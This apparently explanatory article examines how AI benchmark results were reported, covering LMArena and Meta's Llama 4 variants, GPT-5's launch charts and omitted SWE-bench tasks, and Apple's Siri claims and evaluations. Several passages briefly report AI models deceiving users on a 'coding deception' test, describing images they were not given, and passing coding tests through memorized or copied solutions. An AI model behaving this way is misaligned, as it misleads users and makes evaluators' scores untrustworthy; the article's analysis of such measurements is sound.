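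FrontierMath later turned out to contain many mistakes. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Digital Applied (2026) reports that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, a set of especially hard problems that Epoch AI added after the o3 dispute, rose from about 35% to 72.5% after the corrections. Both of o3's scores come from the uncorrected versions, so they probably understate what o3 could do.

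Newer models now solve most of FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1–3, the part on which OpenAI and Epoch AI had tested o3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of Tier 4, missing about one problem. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. ARC Prize has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3.

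### How the Arena leaderboard rates models

Meta's disputed launch figure came from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena that scores models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. Anyone can visit the site and type in a prompt. Two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, in a contest called a battle.

A model's share of battles won would be a poor measure, because some models face weaker opponents than others. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives every competitor a rating R and treats the chance that A beats B as

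P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software calculates the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. People often call these ratings Elo scores, after the similar system in chess. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a lead of 200 points gives it 76%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 1417 means nothing without other models' ratings to compare it with.

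The leaderboard measures which answers visitors prefer. They may prefer an answer because it is correct, or because it is friendly, long and neatly laid out. Few will check a difficult proof before voting.

### Llama 4 Maverick's 1417

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models that developers could download and run on their own machines. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) presented the smaller, Scout, as the best multimodal model in its class. For the larger, Maverick, the launch text mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. That score put the experimental version above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the leader.

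Developers soon noticed that the Maverick they had downloaded behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the tested model was labeled "optimized for conversationality". Meta's announcement was therefore accurate in calling it "experimental", but the score appeared in a paragraph about the released Maverick, as evidence of its "best-in-class performance to cost ratio". Readers could not tell how much the two versions differed.

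LMArena responded to the complaints by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. They show that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also offers a "style control" ranking, which statistically separates the effects of length and formatting from those of content. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. Fifth place was still a strong result, so style can explain only part of the model's success.

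The public version then entered the leaderboard and ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautioned against reading too much into the rank, because very small differences in rating separated many models. It also noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above two widely used Claude models. A developer choosing a model for programming would have been wrong to conclude from this that Qwen 2.5 was better.

The public version's results on other tests were mixed. Maverick ranked ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3 on Artificial Analysis' index of standard benchmarks. The firm later raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 just by accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A". Llama 4 did much worse on long documents. Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, but Scout scored 15.6% on Fiction.live's reading-comprehension test with stories of 120,000 tokens. Maverick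 scored 28.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

### What Meta, LMArena and Yann LeCun said

Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that Meta explained it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the quality users saw was uneven because hosting services had installed the models in a hurry, and that these installations would take several days to fix. He also denied a more serious rumor, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions: "that's simply not true and we would never do that."

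LMArena mainly blamed Meta. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized to please human voters. It added that it was changing its own policies to prevent similar confusion, which suggests that the old policies were open to Meta's interpretation.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team used different models for different benchmarks to get higher scores. He also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

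Meta's explanation had covered only the Arena score, while LeCun spoke of benchmarks in the plural. If LeCun is right, no single Meta model, released or unreleased, had all the abilities the launch figures seemed to describe. His statement does not support the rumor about test questions, however, because choosing a different model for each test is a different kind of misconduct from training a model on the answers.

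### Why the best of many variants looks too good

Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of one model on the leaderboard under different names. The model's true rating is 1300. After about 1,200 votes each, the measured ratings have a standard error of about 10 points, so one copy might get 1294 and another 1311. If the company publishes only the highest of the ten ratings, it will publish about 1315 on average. The chance of scoring at least 10 points above 1300 is 16% for a single copy and 82% for the best of ten.

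The extra 15 points are luck, and they tend to disappear when new visitors vote on the winning copy. More copies inflate the best score further, but slowly. The best of 27 would average about 1320.

Real variants also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is usually better than the others as well as helped by luck. Suppose the true ratings of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 30 points, with the same standard error of 10. The winner will then score about 49 points above the average variant, with roughly 44 points from higher quality and 5 from luck. Customers get the 44-point improvement if the company releases the winner, but may get none of it if the company releases another variant under the same name.

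### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that privately testing many variants was common on the leaderboard. The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that developers were testing under code names, they also collected 5,800 battles directly from the site, including the models' answers to questions about their identity.

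Researchers counted as many as 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also tested many models privately. LMArena let these developers keep the scores of unsuccessful variants secret, and according to their study, it had told only a few companies that this was possible. LMArena also did not guarantee that the model on the public leaderboard was the one a developer sold.

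Singh and colleagues estimated that publishing the best of ten variants could raise a developer's score by about 100 points. For the best of ten to score that far above the average, the measured ratings need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck alone could not produce that much spread unless each variant had received very few votes, so the variants must differ a great deal in how much visitors like them. Variants that a company builds in the same month may be more alike, which would make the gain smaller. The estimate is best read as what selection can do under favorable conditions, and it does not show that Meta gained 100 points from its 27 variants.

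Private testing also gives a developer data on what visitors ask and which answers they like. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because of that similarity, the gain may be weak evidence of better general ability.

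The study also found problems with the ratings of older models. LMArena had silently retired 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry method connects models through shared opponents, and each removal weakens those connections.

Several researchers on the study worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said they began to investigate after one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles. They raised the matter in November 2024, and LMArena published a policy the next month that promised consistent sampling, but they continued to see differences. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to be careful with their estimates, such as the 100 points. It matters less for the 27 variants, since LMArena has the records to correct a wrong count.

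Singh and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to test unreleased models anonymously. They recommend a public limit on how many private variants a developer can test at a time, for example three, and a ban on withdrawing scores. If Meta had published all of its variants' scores along with the experimental Maverick's 1417, readers could have seen whether that version was typical or an outlier.

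## GPT-5: the livestream charts and the written record

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025, and began rolling it out to customers the same day. People argued about two badly made charts and then about a footnote on the number of tasks behind the main coding score, whereas the dispute over o3 had been about which version OpenAI tested. OpenAI published one post for the public and another for developers on the day of the livestream, so readers could check the slides against them.

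### Two charts with opposite errors

The first chart appeared five minutes into the video, according to FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025). It showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 Python problems. GPT-5 scored 74.9% when it reasoned at length before answering and 52.8% when it did not. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 69.1% and 30.8%, but their bars were equally tall. The 52.8% bar was also taller than the 69.1% bar, and nearly twice as tall according to Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*.

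The chart's numbers were correct, but its bars were out of proportion, and a single wrong bar could explain this. If OpenAI drew o3's bar at GPT-4o's height and everything else to scale, the 52.8% bar would be 1.7 times as tall as o3's, which roughly fits Landymore's description. The error greatly exaggerated GPT-5's lead over o3. GPT-5's full bar would have been 2.4 times as tall as o3's, though its score was only 8% higher.

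The second chart, about half an hour into the video, showed how often models misled users about what they had done or could do. For "coding deception", a test with impossible coding tasks, GPT-5 was labeled 50.0% and o3 47.4%, but GPT-5's bar was much shorter. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* estimates that o3's bar was about three times as tall, and reports that OpenAI's corrected chart put GPT-5 at 16.5%. o3's rate is 2.9 times that corrected figure, which matches the original bars, so the error was in GPT-5's label.

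Another pair of bars on the same slide was drawn in proportion, according to PC Gamer. They showed results from a test in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts to see whether a model would describe them anyway. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

The wrong label made GPT-5 look slightly more deceptive than its predecessor, when GPT-5's measured deception rate was only about a third of its predecessor's. This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, since the error tripled the reported rate and made its own model look worse.

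### The apology and the corrections

Sam Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" on X, and the company's official account apologized for an "unintentional chart crime". Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* also reports his explanation on Reddit that one slide had accurate numbers but the wrong bars, and that on another "we screwed up numbers". Both descriptions match the charts. He blamed human error, saying that "people were working late and were very tired". Nobody produced evidence that GPT-5 had made the charts itself, as many viewers had joked.

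Based on the corrected figure, the charts made GPT-5 seem worse at avoiding deception than it was. Tech.co wrote that they made it seem better, which would be true if 50.0% were the real rate.

OpenAI corrected the charts in its launch post but did not change the livestream recording. PC Gamer complained that the original video was still on OpenAI's YouTube channel, and took this as a sign that the company was not very bothered. The complaint is reasonable, because the corrected post includes a replay of the livestream, where visitors can still see the wrong charts.

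PC Gamer also noticed that the corrected coding chart came with a note that the scores covered 477 tasks, not 500. Some observers, including Elon Musk, wondered whether OpenAI had dropped a few tasks that hurt its score in order to beat a competitor.

### What the written posts added

The livestream showed a few headline scores, including 88% on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing. AIwire (2025) reports that OpenAI said GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam but did not give the margin. OpenAI staff also warned that formal evaluations do not cover every real-world use.

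OpenAI's posts disclosed the test settings. A methodology note in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) explains that the company tested all models at "high" reasoning effort, the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. ChatGPT used a router, software that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question. Many users would therefore have received answers from a weaker setup than the one behind the 74.9%. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article in The Batch, reports that the router also malfunctioned at launch. Developers could choose the effort level, but the default was "medium".

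OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) has much more detail, including tables with 29 rows of results for eight OpenAI models. It also discloses that GPT-5 received a short extra prompt on SWE-bench Verified to verify its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI said the same prompt had not helped o3.

Some of the results in the tables are weaker than the text above them suggests. OpenAI highlighted GPT-5's 96.7% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service work, where o3 scored 58.2%. On the airline part, o3 scored higher than GPT-5, with 64.8% against 62.6%. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 made about 80% fewer factual errors than o3 on two sets of fact-seeking questions, but o3 was unusually error-prone. The older GPT-4.1 had slightly lower error rates than GPT-5 on both parts of one set (0.7% against 1.0%, and 1.1% against 1.2%), although GPT-5 was clearly better on the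 other, with 2.8% against 6.7%.

The tables also list o3 at 15.8% on FrontierMath, much closer to Epoch AI's 10% than to the figure of over 25% from the December 2024 livestream. GPT-5's score of 26.3% looks like almost no progress if it is compared only with o3's launch figure.

Another footnote concerns MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a long conversation. OpenAI replaced the default grading model, GPT-4o, with o3-mini because GPT-4o often scored answers wrongly. This may well be an improvement, but it changes the scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, reported both results for GPT-4.1, 38.3% with the default grader and 46.2% with o3-mini. For GPT-5 in August, OpenAI gave only the o3-mini result, 69.6%. Developers could not properly compare that figure with other companies' scores from the default grader.

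For the grading details of its factuality tests, and for more on deception, OpenAI referred readers to a third document, the system card.

### The 23 missing tasks

In its developer post, OpenAI said in one place that it left out 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they "could not run on our infrastructure" and in another that their solutions did not reliably pass there. If a known correct solution fails the tests on a company's machines, a model's correct solution may fail too, so the result is weak evidence of the model's ability.

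The 23 tasks OpenAI omitted for GPT-5 are the same 23 it had listed as omitted with GPT-4.1 in April. The closest rival, Claude Opus 4.1, was released only two days before GPT-5, with a score of 74.5%, so the suspicion that OpenAI picked the tasks to beat a rival does not hold up. Anthropic knew about the practice, and its *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) notes that Anthropic's scores cover all 500 problems and OpenAI's cover 477.

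The omitted tasks are also unevenly spread across projects. Seven of the 23 come from the plotting library Matplotlib and only two from the web framework Django, although by Willison's count the full benchmark has 34 Matplotlib tasks and 231 Django tasks. Installation problems would tend to cluster by project in this way, but difficulty might too.

OpenAI was less open about the effect on the score. With GPT-4.1, it had added that counting the 23 tasks as failures would lower the result from 54.6% to 52.1%. It did not include the equivalent figure in either GPT-5 post, but a reader can work it out. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357.3 solved tasks. (No whole number of tasks gives 74.9%, so the score is probably an average over several runs.)

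| Assumption about the 23 omitted tasks | GPT-5's score on all 500 | Difference from Opus 4.1's 74.5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 fails all of them | 71.5% | −3.0 points |
| GPT-5 solves about 15 | 74.5% | none |
| GPT-5 solves them at its usual rate, about 17 | 74.9% | +0.4 points |
| GPT-5 solves all of them | 76.1% | +1.6 points |

The order of the two models therefore depends on tasks that OpenAI did not score. The first row is a worst case, not a likely result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such omissions as fairly common. Anthropic, for example, used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it fixed the problems and moved to all 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs. When it removed them from another group's results for the smaller GPT-5 mini, the score fell only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

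Even if the omitted tasks made no difference, a lead of 0.4 points, or two tasks in 500, would mean very little. Based on the standard error of the difference, the 95% interval for GPT-5's lead runs from about −5 to +6 points if the models' results are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.7, the top of the range Anthropic found for frontier models, it still runs from −2.6 to +3.4. A benchmark would need around 27,000 tasks of this kind to distinguish such a small lead from zero.

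The two companies' test conditions also differed. Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 without extended thinking, its term for long reasoning before an answer, and gave it only a command line and a file editor. OpenAI ran GPT-5 at high effort with the extra prompt. OpenAI's coding slide compared GPT-5 only with other OpenAI models, but the launch post claimed a new "state of the art" in real-world coding. GPT-5's 74.9% could not support that claim against Opus 4.1.

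### Outside tests soon after launch

A day later, the benchmark's maintainers published a fairer comparison, running GPT-5 and other companies' models in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent (SWE-bench, 2025). GPT-5 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 at a much lower cost, but the older Claude Opus 4 scored higher than both. GPT-5 mini was about 5 points behind GPT-5 and scored 59.9% on the maintainers' leaderboard, which puts GPT-5 at roughly 65%, about 10 points below OpenAI's figure.

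The 23 missing tasks could have lowered the score by at most about a third of that gap, so buyers had more reason to ask about OpenAI's harness and settings than about them. But according to Epoch AI, the maintainers' prompt resembles the one Anthropic uses, so their test may have suited Claude somewhat better.

GPT-5 did well on several other tests. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the model led Artificial Analysis' index, an average of ten benchmarks, at high and medium effort, ahead of xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. It also beat o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on a creative writing benchmark. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*, the model ranked first on LMArena's text leaderboard.

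Grok 4 beat GPT-5 on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, narrowly on ARC-AGI-1 (66.7% to 65.7%) and by a wider margin on the harder ARC-AGI-2 (16% to 9.9%). The newsletter called GPT-5 state-of-the-art in most respects but "not a step-change improvement" over competing systems or OpenAI's own recent models. This is a fair reading of the outside results, though a glance at the coding chart gave a very different impression.

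### What became of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Progress had slowed, with the best reported score rising only from GPT-5's 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI concluded that the remaining failures came largely from the benchmark rather than the models.

Three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, but it took at least six engineers examining each suspect problem to find the roughly 82 flawed tasks. The engineers found that some tests were too strict and others checked functions that the description left out. For example, one task described only one of three bugs that the original programmers had fixed together, but its tests covered all three. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 83.6%, so a score of 80.9%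 was already close to the practical limit.

Models could pass the flawed tasks if they remembered the original solutions. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not explicitly ask for. The parameter came from a later version of Django. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word.

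OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because its models were no longer clearly in front. At about the same time, the maintainers reran current models in the same harness, and Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. But OpenAI published examples that outsiders could check, and it reported evidence of contamination in its own model as well as its competitors'.

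Later scores support its case. As of September 1, 2026, Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all well above 83.6%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

As a replacement, OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers found 249. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which raises scores. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that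 Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks for testing models, because the tests in real projects were written to check one particular change and often reject other correct solutions.

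## Apple Intelligence: features shown without test results

Google, xAI, OpenAI and Meta launched their models with scores that outsiders could check. Apple promoted a new version of Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, with a demonstration and advertisements but no such score, and customers had no product to test for almost two years. Some of them sued, arguing that Apple had sold phones by advertising features that did not exist. Apple did publish evaluations of its language models for technical readers in 2025 and 2026, but these measure the quality of the models' answers, not how often Siri completes a task.

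### From the 2024 demonstration to the delay

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac that included a more personal Siri. This Siri would use information from a customer's messages and email and take actions inside apps. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Apple promoted it in ads and videos when the iPhone 16 launched that September. In March 2025, Apple delayed the new Siri features and pulled the ads. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Apple still had not delivered the features in May 2026.

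In their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the buyers' lawyers, Clarkson, King and colleagues, alleged that Apple had shown the new Siri as fully working, including in a video with the actor Bella Ramsey, when it did not yet exist. They also cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers were more interested in the upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature.

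Apple replied that it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the start that they would arrive over time. This is a reasonable answer to someone who read the whole announcement, but a weaker one to someone who saw a commercial in which Siri did something no iPhone on sale could do.

Even a genuine demonstration is poor evidence of reliability. If a feature works only 30% of the time, a company that films ten attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one success. Nobody has shown that Apple picked its footage this way. But Apple published no success rate, and viewers cannot tell from a successful demonstration whether a feature works 30% or 99% of the time.

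### The finding on "available now"

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reviewed Apple's claims as part of its routine monitoring. It can recommend changes to an ad but cannot impose fines. The inquiry covered the Apple Intelligence web page and promotional materials for the iPhone 16 and 16 Pro, according to *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), a statement from the NAD's parent organization, BBB National Programs. The NAD examined claims about notifications and image generation as well as Siri.

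The web page had described Apple Intelligence as "available now". On April 22, 2025, the NAD said this conveyed that every feature listed on the page was available, but some were not when Apple first added the phrase.

MacRumors' *Apple Complies With Recommendation to Remove 'Available Now' From Apple Intelligence Page* (2025) quotes Apple as disagreeing with the NAD's findings "related to features that are available to users now" but agreeing to follow its recommendations. Taken literally, that objection does not cover the new Siri, which was not available. Apple had already removed the "Available Now" label in late March, according to Thurrott's *Apple Removes ‘Available Now’ Label From its Apple Intelligence Page*. The NAD published its recommendation about a month later.

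### The $250 million settlement

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, filed the first lawsuit on March 19, 2025, and others followed. The two sides reached an agreement in principle that December and filed the full settlement on May 5, 2026. Apple will pay $250 million and admits no wrongdoing. It told Reuters that it had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features" (Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*).

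*Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, July 17, 2026) limits the settlement to US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model, including the 16e, in the United States between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025, for purposes other than resale. These purchases total about 37 million phones. Claimants must also state that they expected a Siri feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it.

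The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it can rise to $95 or fall below $25 depending on the number of valid claims. Lawyers' fees of up to $70 million and other costs come out of the fund first, which leaves about $174 million. Lake cites a calculation by the newsletter TidBITS that payments would be $25 with about 7 million claims and $95 with about 1.8 million.

In November 2026 the buyers' lawyers said that claimants would probably receive at least $61.06 per phone, the amount their own experts estimate that buyers overpaid. There is enough money to pay that much only if there are no more than about 2.8 million claims, or 8% of the phones. Across all 37 million phones, the experts' estimate, which no trial has tested, comes to about $2.3 billion, roughly nine times what Apple is paying.

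Five of the plaintiffs objected that the settlement treated claims the same even though they differed greatly in value. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the new Siri features had the same underlying value on every eligible phone.

Buyers can file claims until December 21, 2026. PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* reports that the court moved the final approval hearing from September 29, 2027, to February 24, 2027. Nobody will receive money before then, and an appeal would delay payment further.

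The Mac developer Michael Tsai (2026) wrote in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* that $25 was little consolation to someone who had bought a phone costing $800 or more for features that never shipped. But he was unsure what would be better, since a longer return period would do little for people who no longer have their old phone. He also quoted the developer Manton Reece, who complained that such lawsuits are now rarely about customers and mostly benefit lawyers.

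The settlement also leaves open how much of the new Siri worked in June 2024. The buyers' lawyers probably know, because they reviewed tens of thousands of pages of Apple's technical, marketing and internal documents and obtained sworn testimony from Apple staff. If the court approves the settlement, there will be no trial in this case to make that evidence public. It might still emerge in two shareholder lawsuits over the same delays, which the settlement does not cover.

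### Apple's 2025 technical report

While customers waited for Siri, Apple published a fairly detailed technical report on the models behind Apple Intelligence. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) covers a small model that runs on the phone and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers. Apple tested both against other companies' models, using the same open-source evaluation software for all of them and leaving out reasoning modes.

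The report includes scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test that Google cited when it launched Gemini; MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU; and MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages.

| Model | MMLU | MGSM | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Server models** | | | |
| Apple server | 80.20% | 87.09% | 74.60% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84.88% | 90.34% | 80.24% |
| GPT-4o | 85.70% | 90.30% | 84.00% |
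| Qwen-3-235B | 87.52% | 92.00% | 82.95% |
| **Small models** | | | |
| Apple on-device | 67.85% | 74.91% | 60.60% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.37% | 64.80% | 56.53% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 75.10% | 82.97% | 66.52% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.81% | 74.74% | 56.71% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 57.84% | 77.77% | 50.93% |

Apple deserves credit for publishing a table in which its server model comes last in every column. The model trailed OpenAI's GPT-4o by 5.5 percentage points on MMLU, 3.2 on MGSM and 9.4 on MMMLU. When Apple published the table, GPT-4o was more than a year old, and OpenAI had released the stronger o3 three months earlier.

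The report's summary ranks Apple's models more favorably than the benchmark results do. It says that in public benchmarks and human evaluations, both models "match or surpass comparably sized open baselines". But Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which Apple later describes as comparable in size to its server model, scored 3 to 6 points higher on all three benchmarks. Apple also says that its on-device model beat Gemma-3n-E4B on MGSM, although its own table has the Google model ahead, 77.77% to 74.91%.

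Human grading produced somewhat different results. Graders compared the models' responses on tasks such as summarizing, brainstorming, coding and using software tools. Apple reports that its server model did well against Scout but was behind GPT-4o and Qwen-3-235B. The on-device model did well against Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3n-E4B and was competitive with Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. On questions about images, the server model was behind both Scout and GPT-4o.

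Scout scored higher on the benchmarks, but graders preferred Apple's server model for text. Both results can be right, because a model may know fewer facts and still write a summary that people prefer. Apple tuned its models for everyday tasks like summarization.

### The model that runs on the phone

The 67.85% in the table is the on-device model's score before compression. To fit the model into a phone's memory, Apple stores most of its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, with 2 bits each instead of 16. According to the report, compression and the other optimizations lowered the on-device model's MMLU score from 67.8% to 64.4% and its score on an instruction-following test from 85.1% to 82.3%. The server model, which Apple compressed less, lost 0.8 points on MMLU and gained 1.1 on the instruction-following test.

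The compressed model on customers' phones scores 64.4%, below Qwen-2.5-3B's 66.37%, while the uncompressed version scores above Qwen. Comparing the compressed model with Qwen is unfair to Apple, because anyone running Qwen on a phone would probably have to compress it too. Apple used the compressed model in some of the human evaluations and marked which ones.

A shorter web post, Apple (2025), reports instead that compression *improved* the on-device model's MMLU score by 1.5%. Apple updated the post's charts on the day it released the technical report, to match the newer model versions and tests. The 1.5% may be left over from an earlier version. A developer who found only the web post would have thought that compression did not harm the model's general knowledge.

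### The 2026 preference tests

On June 8, 2026, Apple introduced its third generation of models in a post for technical readers. Apple developed the five models with Google and said they would power "an entirely new Siri". The post has no MMLU scores and no comparisons with other companies' models. Most of its results come from preference tests against Apple's earlier systems.

In a preference test, as in a Chatbot Arena battle, a human grader compares two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The result is the share of prompts on which the graders preferred each model. Apple used in-house graders, who considered whether a response followed the instructions and was true, and how well it was presented.

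| Test | New preferred | Old preferred | Remainder | New model's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device model, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66.2% |
| Cloud model, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88.1% |
| Cloud model, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 79.7% |
| Dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 71.7% |

The first two columns of figures are Apple's. The remainder is 100% minus their sum, and is presumably ties. The last column is the new model's wins as a share of the prompts on which the graders had a preference. For on-device text, this is 45.6 / (45.6 + 23.3), or 66.2%.

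Ties make the win rates easy to misread. The new on-device model won 45.6% of the text comparisons, almost twice as many as it lost. The new cloud model won a smaller share of the image comparisons, 37.8%, but when graders had a preference, they chose it 79.7% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the on-device model on text.

Apple switches between the two ways of counting. It says that graders preferred the new on-device model's understanding of images "more than 61 percent of the time" in cases where they preferred one version over the other. Counted the same way, the 45.6% for text becomes 66.2%. If Apple rounded down from something under 62%, the model improved less on images than on text, although comparing 61% with 45.6% suggests the opposite.

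A tie can also mean that the grader found both responses excellent or both useless. The percentages are the same in either case, though the two outcomes are very different for a customer.

Apple does not give the number of prompts, so readers cannot calculate an exact margin of error. They can still check whether chance could explain the lead. If *w* and *l* are the shares of wins and losses among *n* independent prompts, the standard error of the lead is

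SE = √((w + l − (w − l)²)/n)

If Apple had used only 100 prompts, the on-device model's lead of 22.3 points would have a standard error of 8 points and a 95% interval from about 7 to 38. Apple very likely used many more, so the improvement is almost certainly real, at least on Apple's prompts and as judged by Apple's graders.

Those graders are a larger source of doubt. In its 2025 report, Apple found that human graders disagreed on about 20% to 30% of the preference data it had collected for training, usually because the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. Some of the new model's losses may therefore have depended on which grader saw the response. Apple also does not state in the post whether the graders knew which model had written each response. If they did, employees might have favored the new model.

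Some of Apple's other results are harder to interpret because Apple reports them without baseline scores. Apple says "overall response satisfaction" was roughly 36% higher in relative terms for the new cloud model than for the 2025 server model, which could mean a rise from 25% to 34% or from 60% to 82%. Apple provides more detail for its new voices, which human evaluators rated 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.87 for the existing system. On conversational text, the new voices averaged 4.24, compared with 3.82. The model behind them runs only on Apple's most capable chips, so they will not be available on many older devices.

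All of these results describe models that were still in development. Apple said it would keep improving them during the beta period. The released models may well be better, but as with o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, customers did not necessarily get the version the company had tested.

### Why a win over last year's model cannot rank the new one

The cloud model won 88.1% of the decided comparisons with the old model. That is a big improvement, but a developer can't tell from it whether the new model is better than a competitor's, because that depends on how far behind the old model was.

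Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which LMArena uses for its ratings, the odds from two comparisons can be multiplied. Excluding ties, the new cloud model's odds of beating the old one are about 7.4 to 1. Suppose the old model won 20% of its comparisons with some rival, or odds of 1 to 4. The new model's odds against that rival would then be 7.4 × 0.25, or about 1.9 to 1, so it should win 65% of the time. If the old model won only 5% of the time, the new one should win 28%. Apple's figure is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show whether the new model beats the rival.

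In 2025 Apple reported that its server model trailed GPT-4o, but even an exact score from that test would not show how Apple's models compare now. The prompts and graders may have changed since then, and GPT-4o is no longer the leading model. A developer would need a direct comparison with current rivals. Apple may have meant to supply one later, since it promised a technical report with "updated evaluations and benchmarks" for that summer. It also published a technical report in 2025, about five weeks after the June conference.

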